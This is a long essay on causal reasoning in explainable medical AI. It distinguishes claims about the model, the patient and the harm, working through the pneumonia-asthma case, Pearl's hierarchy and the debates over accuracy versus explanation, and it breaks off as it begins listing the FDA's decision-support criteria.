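# Causal Reasoning in Explainable AI for Medicine and Other Safety-Critical Uses: What Explanations Must Show to Support Accountability

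## What an explanation of a medical AI output claims

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to explain why an AI model produced a particular output. In medicine, the model usually makes predictions. Developers fit a mathematical function to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, then use it to turn a new patient's data (age, blood tests, a scan) into a number such as the probability of dying. This is now ordinary practice. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* cites an American Medical Association survey from late 2024 in which about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in their clinical work.

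Many of the most accurate models, especially neural networks, have so many parameters that nobody can tell from them why one patient scored 0.3 and another 0.1. Explanations of these "black box" models have to be post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes them afterwards. The procedure might rank the patient's variables by how much each contributed, colour the influential regions of a scan, or state which change in the input would have changed the output. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which is so simple that its own structure is the explanation. The usual example is a one-page score sheet.

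Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a post hoc explanation matching a black box in every respect would be an interpretable version of the model, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation, they argue, either departs from the model somewhere or leaves its user unsure whether it does. This probably goes too far as an argument against all post hoc explanation. A narrow statement, such as "with normal blood pressure the score would have been 0.2", can be exactly true of a model that nobody understands as a whole, though someone still has to test the statement.

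Much of the demand for explanations comes from accountability, which means being obliged to give reasons for a decision to someone who can judge them and impose consequences, such as a patient, a hospital review board, a regulator or a court. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, points out that clinicians may have to base a decision partly on an AI output while they alone bear the legal consequences of getting it wrong. Reasons are useful to them only if they are true and about the right thing. In CHAI's example, a model flags a patient for sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. At best, the explanation method has established that the blood pressure entry raised the model's score, but a doctor will naturally take it to mean that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure.

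### The pneumonia model

The best-known case of this confusion comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they scored 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Logistic regression, a much simpler formula that adds up weighted variables, scored 0.77. But another team member's method, trained on the same kind of data, produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

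Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the asthmatic patients in the data did die less often than everyone else. Hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the care worked well enough to lower their death rate below that of other patients. The project could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by deleting the variable, but the team worried that the neural networks might have learned other patterns that no readable rule had exposed. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to send them home. The project therefore dropped the neural networks and used logistic regression.

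The intensive-care explanation rests on less evidence than most retellings suggest. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account from inside the project, reports that the doctors considered the rule and said it was "probably" a true pattern. Caruana's (2017) lecture slides, *Transparent ML*, add that people with asthma often seek care sooner, and that it would be unethical to collect the data that would correct the pattern. The causal explanation therefore comes from clinical judgement, which is very plausible but was not tested by experiment.

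Some numbers make the mechanism easier to see. All of them are invented.

| | Death rate with intensive care | Death rate without it | Share who get intensive care | Death rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 20% | 95% | 5.75% |
| No asthma | 4% | 12% | 20% | 10.4% |

The last column is a weighted average. For patients with asthma it is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%, and for the others 0.20 × 4% + 0.80 × 12% = 10.4%. A model given the asthma entry but not the care that followed will learn that asthma cuts the risk almost in half. Yet asthma raises the risk at either level of care, from 4% to 5% with intensive care and from 12% to 20% without it. If a hospital kept asthmatic patients out of intensive care because of their low score, their death rate would rise from 5.75% to 20%, or more than 140 extra deaths per thousand patients with asthma.

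Under the hospital's existing practice, asthma did lower these patients' risk, by getting them into intensive care. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024), which retells the case, calls this kind of figure a risk "under current care". But the person reading the score is deciding whether to keep to current care, and for that decision the relevant figures are 5% and 20%.

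Suppose an explanation method outputs "asthma lowered the score". This statement is true of the model but false as a claim about how dangerous pneumonia is for this patient.

A more faithful explanation would not have helped. For their 2015 paper Caruana and colleagues fitted an inherently interpretable model to 14,199 patients from the old study, 10.86% of whom had died. The model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

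where y is the outcome, each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one variable adds to the risk score, each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of variables, β₀ is a baseline, and g converts probabilities into the scale on which the scores add up. Anyone can look up the asthma term, and the term is exactly what the model uses. It came out negative again. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, which the authors suspected of having the same origin. An expert can set such a term to zero or redraw the curve by hand. But to know that the asthma term needed redrawing and the cancer term did not, the expert had to bring medical knowledge from outside the model. The authors caution that their models "are still based on correlation", however tempting a causal reading may be.

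### Three claims and their evidence

An explanation of a medical AI output can make three different causal claims, and much of the confusion in the field comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

| Claim | What it asserts | In the pneumonia case |
|---|---|---|
| About the model | Changing this input or internal part would change the output | "Without the asthma entry, the score would have been higher" |
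| About the patient | Changing this factor in the patient or the treatment would change the patient's health | "Intensive care would lower this patient's risk of dying" |
| About the harm | This output, decision or failure brought about this injury | "She died because the low score kept her out of intensive care" |

A claim about the model is the easiest to check, because a tester can run the same patient's record twice with one entry changed and compare the outputs, which is impossible with the patient. The tester has to make the change rather than only observe which entries and outputs tend to occur together. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a pattern of internal activity predicts refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be read from that pattern,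 but not that the pattern causes it, because something earlier in the network could be causing both. If altering the pattern changes refusals, that supports the causal claim, but only for the conditions tested.

A claim about a model can be well supported and still make no medical sense. CHAI describes a brain-cancer classifier examined with ReX, a tool that looks for the parts of an image sufficient to make the model give its answer. In one scan, ReX picked out the tumour. In another, which the model also classified correctly, it picked out the eyeball. The eyeball caused the classification, although it did not cause the cancer. Few findings from an explanation would be more useful to a developer.

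Testing the model is not enough to support a claim about the patient. *From virtual pregnancy to digital twin obstetrics* gives the example of a model for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, that relies on ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the uterine artery. Knowing this helps a doctor judge whether the prediction is plausible, but it does not prove that changing the blood flow would change the outcome. That evidence has to come from patients, ideally in a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Without a trial, it has to come from ordinary records, together with assumptions strong enough to make up for the missing randomisation.

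A real model that van Geloven and colleagues examine shows how badly ordinary records can mislead without those assumptions. The PREDICT equations estimate five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using primary care data on more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood pressure medication, the estimate is 11%. If only the medication entry is changed to "no", the estimate falls to 8%. The statement "medication raised the score by three percentage points" correctly describes the model, but treating it as advice to stop the tablets would be dangerous. The most likely reason for the gap is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the risk of disease.

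According to the paper, the 8% can be read as this woman's risk off medication only if three conditions hold. The other variables in the model must account for everything that influences both treatment and outcome. The way patients entered the dataset must not have created a link between treatment and outcome. None of the other variables may be a consequence of the treatment. When developers choose variables for predictive accuracy, nothing ensures that the set meets these conditions, and it usually doesn't.

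A claim about the harm concerns one patient and one chain of events. Supporting it first requires records of which version of the model ran, what it put out, and what the clinician saw and did. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* calls for logs and incident reviews of this sort because an error can come from the model's design, the way a hospital installed it, drift in the data, or the clinician's use of it. The claim also depends on whether the clinician would have acted differently on a different output, and whether the patient would then have fared better. The records alone are not enough to establish either, because they cover only what did happen.

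### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. This scheme explains why evidence for one claim so often fails to support another.

Association is the level of seeing, and it covers questions such as what a doctor can learn about a disease from a symptom. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x holds. Prediction models belong to this level, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places supervised learning, the technique behind them, here.

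The intervention level covers questions about the effects of an action, such as "If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?" The notation is P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets X to the value x from outside instead of observing it at that value.

Counterfactuals belong to the level of imagining. An example is asking whether the aspirin I took made my headache go away. The expression P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ occurred. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of question by time: interventional questions typically look forward from a decision, while counterfactual questions look back at an event. Determining accountability after an injury nearly always requires looking back.

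Pearl's central point is that information from one level cannot by itself answer questions at a higher one, however much data there is. A hospital with a hundred million records of who received intensive care and who died can still establish only associations between intensive care and death, unless it runs an experiment or makes assumptions about how the records came about.

The usual way to write such assumptions down is a structural causal model: a set of equations saying how each variable is produced by its causes. In the formal definition that Karimi (2026), in *Position*, takes over from Pearl, it has four parts: the variables of interest, the unobserved background factors, one equation for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the background factors. For the pneumonia case, with A for asthma, C for care and D for death, the equations could be

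A = f₁(U₁)
C = f₂(A, U₂)
D = f₃(A, C, U₃)

where U₂ might include whether a bed was free and U₃ how aggressive the infection was. The second equation encodes the hospital's habit of sending asthmatic patients to intensive care. To intervene with do(C = ordinary care) is to strike out that equation and write "C = ordinary care" in its place, leaving the others alone. This is why a model trained under the old habit gives bad advice about breaking it: its predictions have the struck-out equation built in.

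The same equations show what confounding is. Asthma influences both care and death, so anyone who compares patients with and without intensive care is partly comparing asthmatics with non-asthmatics. Suppose that 10% of the pneumonia patients in the invented example have asthma. The records would then show a death rate of 4.3% with intensive care and 12.1% without it. To find the effect of the care itself, one computes the death rate separately for each asthma group and averages the results using the group's share of all patients:

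P(D | do(C)) = Σ P(D | C, A) P(A), summed over the values of A

This gives 4.1% if everyone received intensive care and 12.8% if nobody did. The benefit is therefore 8.7 percentage points, while the raw comparison gives 7.7. Confounding biases the estimate only slightly in this example, but in the PREDICT equations it was apparently strong enough to make a protective drug look harmful.

The formula works only if asthma is the sole common cause of intensive care and death. If doctors also sent patients to intensive care because they looked very ill, and nobody recorded that impression, the corrected figures would still be wrong, and no one could detect the error from the data on asthma, care and death. Pearl makes the same point about a similar three-variable graph, where the answer depends entirely on the assumptions. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, concludes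 that such difficulties limit what people can learn from observation but do not make the causal question less meaningful, which seems right for medicine.

### One patient's death

With a complete structural causal model, we can calculate whether an asthmatic patient who died under ordinary care would have lived in intensive care. We first infer from what happened what her background factors must have been, in this case an infection severe enough to kill her under ordinary care. We then change the care to intensive and run the equations again with the same background factors.

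Without the full equations, death rates can only give a range for the probability that intensive care would have saved her. Of 100 patients like her, 20 die with ordinary care and 5 would die with intensive care. The probability is lowest, at 75%, if all 5 are among the 20, because intensive care would then have saved the other 15. It is highest, at 100%, if the 5 are different people who would have died of a complication of intensive care itself. Even a perfect randomised trial would not narrow this range, because it would only provide the two death rates. A single figure requires a further assumption. For example, if intensive care never kills anyone who would have survived without it, the probability is exactly 75%.

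Courts ask a question of this kind. In Pearl's summary of the rule in civil cases, a defendant is responsible if the injured person would probably, meaning with a chance above one half, have escaped the injury had the defendant not acted. This is the but-for test. The decision to withhold intensive care passes it here, since even 75% is well over half. Whether the AI output passes is less clear, because another link comes in. Say there is a 60% chance that the doctor would have chosen intensive care had the score been high, and that this chance has nothing to do with which patients would have benefited. The probability that a correct score would have saved her then lies between 45% and 60%, on both sides of the legal line. (These figures are invented too.)

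The but-for test is also known to fail in cases of overdetermination, where two or more causes are each sufficient for the outcome, so removing any one of them changes nothing. For example, the model might wrongly score the patient as low-risk on a night when the intensive care unit is full. Correcting the score alone would not get her admitted, and neither would freeing a bed alone, so under the test neither failure counts as a cause. Formal definitions of an actual cause exist largely to deal with such cases.

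Claims about the model have the same problem. If a patient has both a fever and low blood pressure, and either is enough to trigger a sepsis alert, deleting one entry leaves the alert in place. A tester who deletes one entry at a time will conclude that neither mattered.

### How causality entered the debate

Early medical AI did not need a separate field of explanation because it reasoned with symbols people could read. MYCIN, an expert system that identified bacteria and recommended antibiotics, could print a trace of its steps. Systems that learn from data lost this ability. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) argued that the methods then available for restoring it did not meet doctors' needs. They wrote that explainability in the technical sense identifies the parts of the algorithm or its input that contributed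 to a result, without reference to any human model of the disease. They coined the word "causability" for the degree to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding in a particular context of use, and they wanted researchers to measure it.

*The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) reviews 51 papers and identifies three views. Some authors treat the absence of causality as the main defect of XAI. Others use XAI to generate hypotheses that scientists can test by experiment. The rest want to build explanation methods on causal tools from the start, which is the approach the reviewers favour. The reviewers also warn that "counterfactual" means something different in XAI than in Pearl's work. A "counterfactual explanation" in XAI is the smallest change to an input that would flip the model's prediction, so it is a claim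 about the model, whereas Pearl's counterfactuals concern what would have happened in the world.

Not everyone agrees that medicine needs explanations of AI outputs. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, trace the dispute to the philosopher Alex London, who argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on treatments whose workings they did not understand, so accuracy should come before explanation. Christian Herzog replied that trust also requires justification and accountability, while Florian Boge and Axel Mosig argued that explanations in medicine should be testable causal hypotheses. Afroogh and colleagues are closer to London's view. They would have experts systematically verify outputs instead of giving users post hoc explanations, and they cite acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding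 how it works.

Doctors may not know how acetaminophen works, but they know what happens when they give it, because clinical trials tested that. The pneumonia networks had no such evidence about the effects of intervening, so the acetaminophen example supports less than it seems to. The networks were accurate on held-out patients, but those patients had all been treated under the old practices. Verification that only checks predictions against past outcomes would miss the asthma error, while a trial of what happens to patients once doctors act on the scores would probably catch it, and hospitals could then manage with less explanation. Much of the dispute therefore depends on which of these tests a developer has run.

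Other authors draw the opposite conclusion from the same worries. Karimi argues that complete explanations require the true causal model of the system in question, but concedes that people rarely have it. Mattioli and Pelillo want post hoc explanations judged by whether they track dependencies that hold up under intervention. That standard seems right for an explanation meant to justify a treatment, but as a general rule it would exclude the eyeball finding, which was valuable precisely because it tracks nothing about cancer.

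These camps mostly agree that "by default, XAI explains the model, not the world", as Afroogh and colleagues write, and CHAI says nearly the same. *Causal AI in Cardiac Arrhythmia* warns cardiologists that the common scoring methods often reflect associations a model has learned rather than tested effects of treatment. *From principles to practice*, a paper on hospital governance of AI, proposes that any on-screen display of feature scores state that they describe the model's behaviour and not causal relationships.

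Whether a warning is enough is still in dispute. CHAI expects that clinicians, who deal with fine distinctions all the time, can judge the usefulness of explanations once they know the danger. Afroogh and colleagues think that words like "reasons" and "decision factors" lead people to infer real-world causes. They also think that developers who sell explanations as a source of trust for doctors can't claim to be describing only the model.

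## Deciding who needs an explanation, and whether they need one

An explanation that helps a developer repair a model may not help a patient choose between treatments. So people have to settle who will use an explanation, and for what, before they compute or judge it. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) defines a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information they need to draw the inferences their purpose requires. "Explainable" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the audience and purpose, just as "big" has none until we know whether we are talking about insects or atoms.

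Nyrup and Robinson's test case is a model from a military hospital in Beijing that predicts whether patients with a disorder of consciousness after brain injury will recover within twelve months. The model is about as transparent as possible, since it is a linear formula with nine inputs, some clinical (such as age) and the others measures of activity in named brain areas. It was right 88% of the time on patients outside the original data. They judge it highly explainable for research because neuroscientists can easily compare its correlations with earlier findings. It is less explainable for a doctor deciding whether to install it in a hospital with different patients. Depression, antidepressants, childhood poverty and even meditation can alter baseline activity in one of the brain networks the formula relies on, and nobody knows whether a different mix of patients would make the predictions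 less accurate. A doctor treating a patient also can't tell whether the model reflects the same biological process as, for example, a blood test. If the blood test points to recovery and the model does not, the doctor needs to know this before deciding how much weight to give each.

The formula is fully visible in all of these cases. The doctors lack knowledge about brains, which no explanation method can extract from the model.

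This definition may be too broad. Nyrup and Robinson admit that the position of the stars could count as a good explanation of a patient's coma if the family believed in astrology and the only purpose were to help them tell a coherent story about it. They reply that truth is nearly always one of the purposes too. It must be one when the purpose is accountability, because nobody can judge a decision by reasons that had nothing to do with it.

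### Six parties and their decisions

Six parties are likely to have to judge a medical AI output or its consequences, and they need different claims.

| Party | Decision | Claim needed | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician at the bedside | Whether to act on this output | About the patient: acting on it would do more good than ignoring it. About the model, if the output looks wrong: what drove it | A trial of care with and without the tool in similar patients; a tested explanation of this output; the tool's known limits |
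| Patient | Whether to accept, refuse or contest the advice | About the patient: how the options compare for someone like them. About the model, if they contest: what it used | Likely results of each option in plain words, with the uncertainty; access to the data behind the output |
| Hospital buying the system | Whether to install it, and for which patients | About patients as a group: using it here would improve care | Trial results, a test on local patients, exact definitions of inputs and outputs |
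| Regulator | Whether to allow sale, and for what use | About patients as a group; about the model, if the maker offers explanations as a safeguard | Evidence for the intended use; tests of the explanations themselves |
| Accident investigator | What to change so that it does not happen again | About the harm, and about the model's part in it | Logs, the exact model version, reruns with one thing changed |
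| Court | Whether someone must answer for an injury | About the harm | Records, plus expert evidence on what would probably have happened otherwise |

Patients' needs are the furthest from what explanation methods produce. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of malignancy and produces a heatmap. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, but the heatmap shows only which parts of the scan most affected the result. Ankolekar proposes that patients learn what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Ankolekar would judge success by whether patients could answer questions on these points after the appointment. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*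 (2026) adds that patients should be able to tell the algorithm's estimate from the clinician's final recommendation.

Patients who want to challenge a decision need more information. The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm would give them a right to know about the data, the risk of bias, the system's accuracy and its role in the decision. In *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, Gerdes (2024) objects that even a patient who knows data science could rarely judge whether a clinical dataset is sound. Gerdes thinks the list is better suited to hospitals deciding whether to buy a system. But a patient can take the information to an expert, so the objection seems to be more about who interprets the information than about whether patients are entitled to it.

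A regulator may have to assess the explanation as a feature of the product. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), a framework for medical imaging from the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes checking whether explanations are consistent, plausible, faithful to the model and useful, in that order. The framework does not represent the agency's policy. Plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a heatmap can highlight the tumour even when the model relied on something else.

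Investigators and courts examine a decision after the event. In *Who moved my scan?*, Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) expect that doctors who now care mainly about accuracy will want explanations more as liability rules develop, because explanations could help create "a defensible record of clinical decision-making". A stored explanation proves what was on the doctor's screen, but it doesn't prove that a different output would have saved the patient.

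### What clinicians ask for

In an early study, *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. All were familiar with machine learning tools. The researchers asked the intensive care staff to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The clinicians saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables the output was based on, how certain it was and where the model tended to fail. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it underperformed.

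Clinicians in more recent interviews put accuracy first. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For one patient, two explanation methods gave different main factors behind the same alert. The participants did not mind this much as long as the alert was right, because either explanation would lead them to examine the patient. But every alert in the exercise was right, and the participants knew what had happened to the patient's vital signs. On a real ward, they would first have to decide whether to believe the alert. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians gain experience with a tool. That is plausible, but they interviewed each participant only once,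 and none had used an AI-driven tool of this kind at work.

Most clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, likewise did not particularly want to know how an algorithm reached its result if high accuracy was guaranteed, but no software comes with that guarantee for the next patient. An HIV clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026) described opening the explanation only when the risk score disagrees with one's own impression, which is probably a common habit. This saves time, but it leaves unexamined the cases where the clinician and the model make the same mistake.

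Clinicians sometimes want information about a model in general rather than an explanation of a particular output. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a skin-lesion classifier that works well only on good photographs. A doctor who knows this can disregard its answer on a blurry photograph, and understanding the mathematics would not help with that decision. In a sepsis project that Nyrup and Robinson describe, clinicians asked what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They did not ask what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause.

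Preferences about format vary from study to study. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of one heart-failure prediction. Most preferred SHAP, a method that divides the prediction among the input variables, because its chart was clear. They valued counterfactual explanations for suggesting actions, and found Anchors, which gives a short if-then rule, too superficial. But *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 interview and focus-group studies and found that clinicians had trouble reading SHAP output in four of the five that discussed it. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (2026), the specialists who run heart-lung machines preferred decision trees to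 counterfactual examples, and one wanted the explanations afterwards as well, for debriefing. Popularity in these studies is a poor reason for choosing a method, because the samples are small and the displays differ so much.

The most worrying finding in this literature, also from the review by Van Dort and colleagues, is that clinicians commonly used the listed features to work out what they could change to improve the patient's outcome. "What you want are modifiable things," one of them said. Most of the models and explanations were not designed for that, so the intended users were drawing untested conclusions about the patient from true claims about the model. Blood pressure tablets, which appear in the PREDICT equations, are also modifiable, and clinicians could misread them in the same way.

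### Accuracy and the drug analogy

Alex London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come before explanation. According to *"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022), London holds that medical knowledge of causes is too limited to justify demanding causal explanations from software, and that this demand could harm patients by pushing developers towards less accurate models.

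Causal reasoning can also mislead. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, recall that doctors used to give dopamine to prevent acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, because it increases urine output. The reasoning seemed sound, but randomised trials then linked dopamine to more kidney injury and more deaths, and doctors stopped giving it.

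Two papers from 2021 applied the argument to post hoc explanation. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues accepted that explanations help developers audit a model, but wanted its use at the bedside to rest on "reliable and experimentally confirmed performance" (quoted by Gerdes). Boris Babic and colleagues warned that a post hoc explanation comes from a second model that only partly mimics the first, so doctors may wrongly believe they understand the first.

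These are persuasive reasons not to treat an explanation as proof that a tool works. The drug analogy is weaker as a defence of relying on accuracy, because the evidence for drugs such as acetaminophen comes from trials. Some AI tools also have trial evidence. Gerdes cites the first randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening, in which the scan-reading workload fell by 44.3% and the investigators concluded that the procedure was safe. She also cites a retrospective study of a whole screening population, in which the investigators concluded that an AI system could feasibly replace the first of the two human readers. The first study is comparable to a drug trial, but the second compares outputs with past results and does not show how the remaining reader would behave once the software had replaced the other.

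Accuracy matters more when the causal claim is already established. Pierce and colleagues point out that doctors mostly reason by classification: treatment X works for condition Y, and this patient has Y. If trials have already shown that X works for Y, the software only has to identify correctly which patients have Y. London's position is strongest in these cases, and many diagnostic tools fit this pattern.

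However, it fails if the software's Y differs from the Y in the trials. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of models predicting acute kidney injury that found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models claimed to follow the same international standard, but most versions of it left out urine output, the standard's strongest predictor of how patients will fare. Even "during 12 hours" can mean in each of the twelve hours or over the whole period. A model could be very accurate by its own definition and still direct a treatment to patients unlike those who benefited in the trials. A precise written definition would reveal this mismatch, unlike a ranking of features.

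Drugs also stay the same, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. Carissa Véliz and colleagues, whom Pierce and colleagues quote, draw this contrast using aspirin, whose mechanism is constant. Raz and colleagues report that manufacturers often prevent such changes by switching off learning before they sell a system, partly because a changed system might need fresh approval. But the hospital using the model still changes. If the model relied on the type of X-ray machine, a new machine could make it much less accurate even with the same software. A trial therefore supports a claim about patients like those in the trial, with that version of the tool used in roughly the same way.

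### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining black boxes and build models that need no separate explanation. One of her reasons is the mismatch between a post hoc explanation and its black box, which Afroogh and colleagues also stress. Her more distinctive argument is that for many datasets, a large number of different models predict about equally well, and the larger that set, the more likely it is to include one that people can read. In her view, researchers who assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability have stopped looking for such a model. She therefore proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

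This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can fit both kinds of model and report the difference. Simple models sometimes do worse. Gerdes notes that a simple model can excel on one dataset and fall short on a harder problem, and Rueda and colleagues report that neural networks beat linear formulas at matching donated livers to recipients. But Rueda and colleagues also cite image models that are both accurate and explainable, so greater accuracy does not always mean less explainability.

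With an interpretable model, a regulator, an investigator or a patient contesting a decision gets a description of the model that is correct by construction. But a clinician cannot learn from that description what would happen if she acted on the model's output, as the readable asthma term in the pneumonia model showed.

### Fairness and responsibility

Rueda and colleagues reply to London with the case of liver allocation, where accuracy seems not to be the only thing that matters. For two decades most countries have given donated livers to the patients most likely to die while waiting, using a score based on three blood measurements. A newer British system uses 28 variables, seven from the donor and 21 from the recipient, to give each liver to the patient in whom it should last longest. It is still linear, so staff can see how much each variable counts, which they cannot do with a neural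 network. Even if developers leave out ethnicity, occupation and address, combinations of clinical variables may act as proxies for them. A patient whom the system passes over may die, and Rueda and colleagues argue that fairness requires an explanation of how the decision was made as well as a good overall result.

Part of this concern does not call for explanations, because an auditor can and should compare allocations and survival across ethnic groups without opening the model. But comparing groups does not show why one woman ranked below someone else, or whether her postcode made the difference through some proxy. Any answer to those questions is a claim about the model, and only tests on the model can support it. Rueda and colleagues sensibly make the demand for explanations depend on scarcity, because opacity matters less when everyone will get a bed and the system only decides the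 order than when some people will get nothing.

The public's view depends on how researchers ask. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) describes a survey of dermatology patients in which explainability carried more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). When British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable system, 86–92% of jurors chose accuracy for healthcare, but they leaned towards explainability for criminal justice. People apparently value explanations but would not give up much accuracy for them when their health is at stake. Rueda and colleagues acknowledge similar findings on transplants and reply that a vote cannot settle an ethical question. They have a point, because most jurors will never be refused treatment themselves.

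Gerdes bases another argument on the doctor's responsibility. She considers a scenario from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which a validated black-box system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first. Gerdes argues that the patient cannot give informed consent unless the doctor can explain why the system ranked that treatment first. She proposes thorough validation, including trials, plus an approximate post hoc explanation.

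The scenario shows that the woman needs reasons, but a post hoc explanation would probably supply the wrong ones. She needs to know how survival and side effects would compare under each treatment, which is a claim about the patient. She also needs to know what the ranking maximises, since she may not want to give up so much for a slightly lower chance of recurrence. A list showing that her age and tumour size drove the output would give her neither piece of information. It would help her doctor notice a mistyped tumour size, which is a good reason to provide it, but Gerdes gives a different reason.

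### Patients now and patients later

Pierce and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by separating today's patient from future ones. They argue that a doctor in a busy intensive care unit can justifiably follow a tool that is more accurate than any alternative, even if nobody knows why it works. Medicine as a whole still has a duty to look for causes, because that is how care improves. If someone invented a drug that completely prevented kidney injury in patients with sepsis, a model that predicts kidney injury perfectly would not be enough to work out how many lives the drug would save, since sepsis also kills in other ways.

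The second half of this is right, but the first half holds only if acting on the output doesn't change the conditions that made it accurate. The asthmatic patient sent home because of a low score is today's patient, and she needs causal knowledge as urgently as any future patient. Pierce and colleagues nearly concede this when they say that accuracy cannot reveal a tool's errors about an individual and may not hold in a different hospital. They also require clinical trials before doctors act on a supposed causal mechanism. Trials should also be required before doctors act on a prediction, whenever doing so would change the patient's care.

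### Which disagreements remain

Much of the disagreement is resolved once each side specifies what it is claiming and who the explanation is for. London and Ghassemi are right that no post hoc explanation can show that using a tool benefits patients, and Rueda and colleagues can accept this. London can also accept that a trial showing average benefit does not tell a patient why she did not get a liver. Mattioli and Pelillo similarly suggest that feature scores may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires a counterfactual or a mechanism. The dopamine case shows that a mechanism is not enough to justify an intervention without a trial, and the counterfactual would have to be about what happens to the patient, not about the model's output.

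Saving more lives can still conflict with giving patients reasons. If an opaque system for allocating livers would save more lives each year than a readable one, someone has to decide whether the patients who are turned down are owed reasons, even if that means fewer lives saved. London's argument supports saving more lives. Rueda and colleagues would allow opaque systems in some circumstances but want the decision made case by case, with more caution where some patients will get nothing. More data could show how many lives are at stake, but it wouldn't settle how to weigh those lives against giving patients reasons.

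The other remaining disagreement is factual. Even a tool that has passed a good trial will be wrong about some patients, and defenders of explanations expect clinicians to catch some of those errors by looking at what drove the output. Ghassemi and Babic expect explanations to give clinicians false reassurance instead. Settling this requires experiments in which some of the outputs are wrong, because clinicians in interviews can report what they would like to see but not whether it would make them notice a mistake.

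## What regulators and data protection law ask to be shown

American law already relies to some extent on clinicians catching errors in this way. In 2016 Congress removed some medical software from the legal definition of a medical device, on condition that health professionals can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves. A good enough explanation can therefore exempt a product from regulatory review in the United States, but not in the European Union. Makers of AI devices there will have to give their customers information in addition to meeting the ordinary device rules, and people affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation.

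None of these rules requires proof of all three kinds of claim. Those written for AI mostly concern the model, and they usually require information but not evidence that the information is faithful. Requirements for evidence about patients come mainly from ordinary device regulation.

### The American criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads the 2016 law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria in it come from the statute. Software escapes the definition of a device only if it meets all four:

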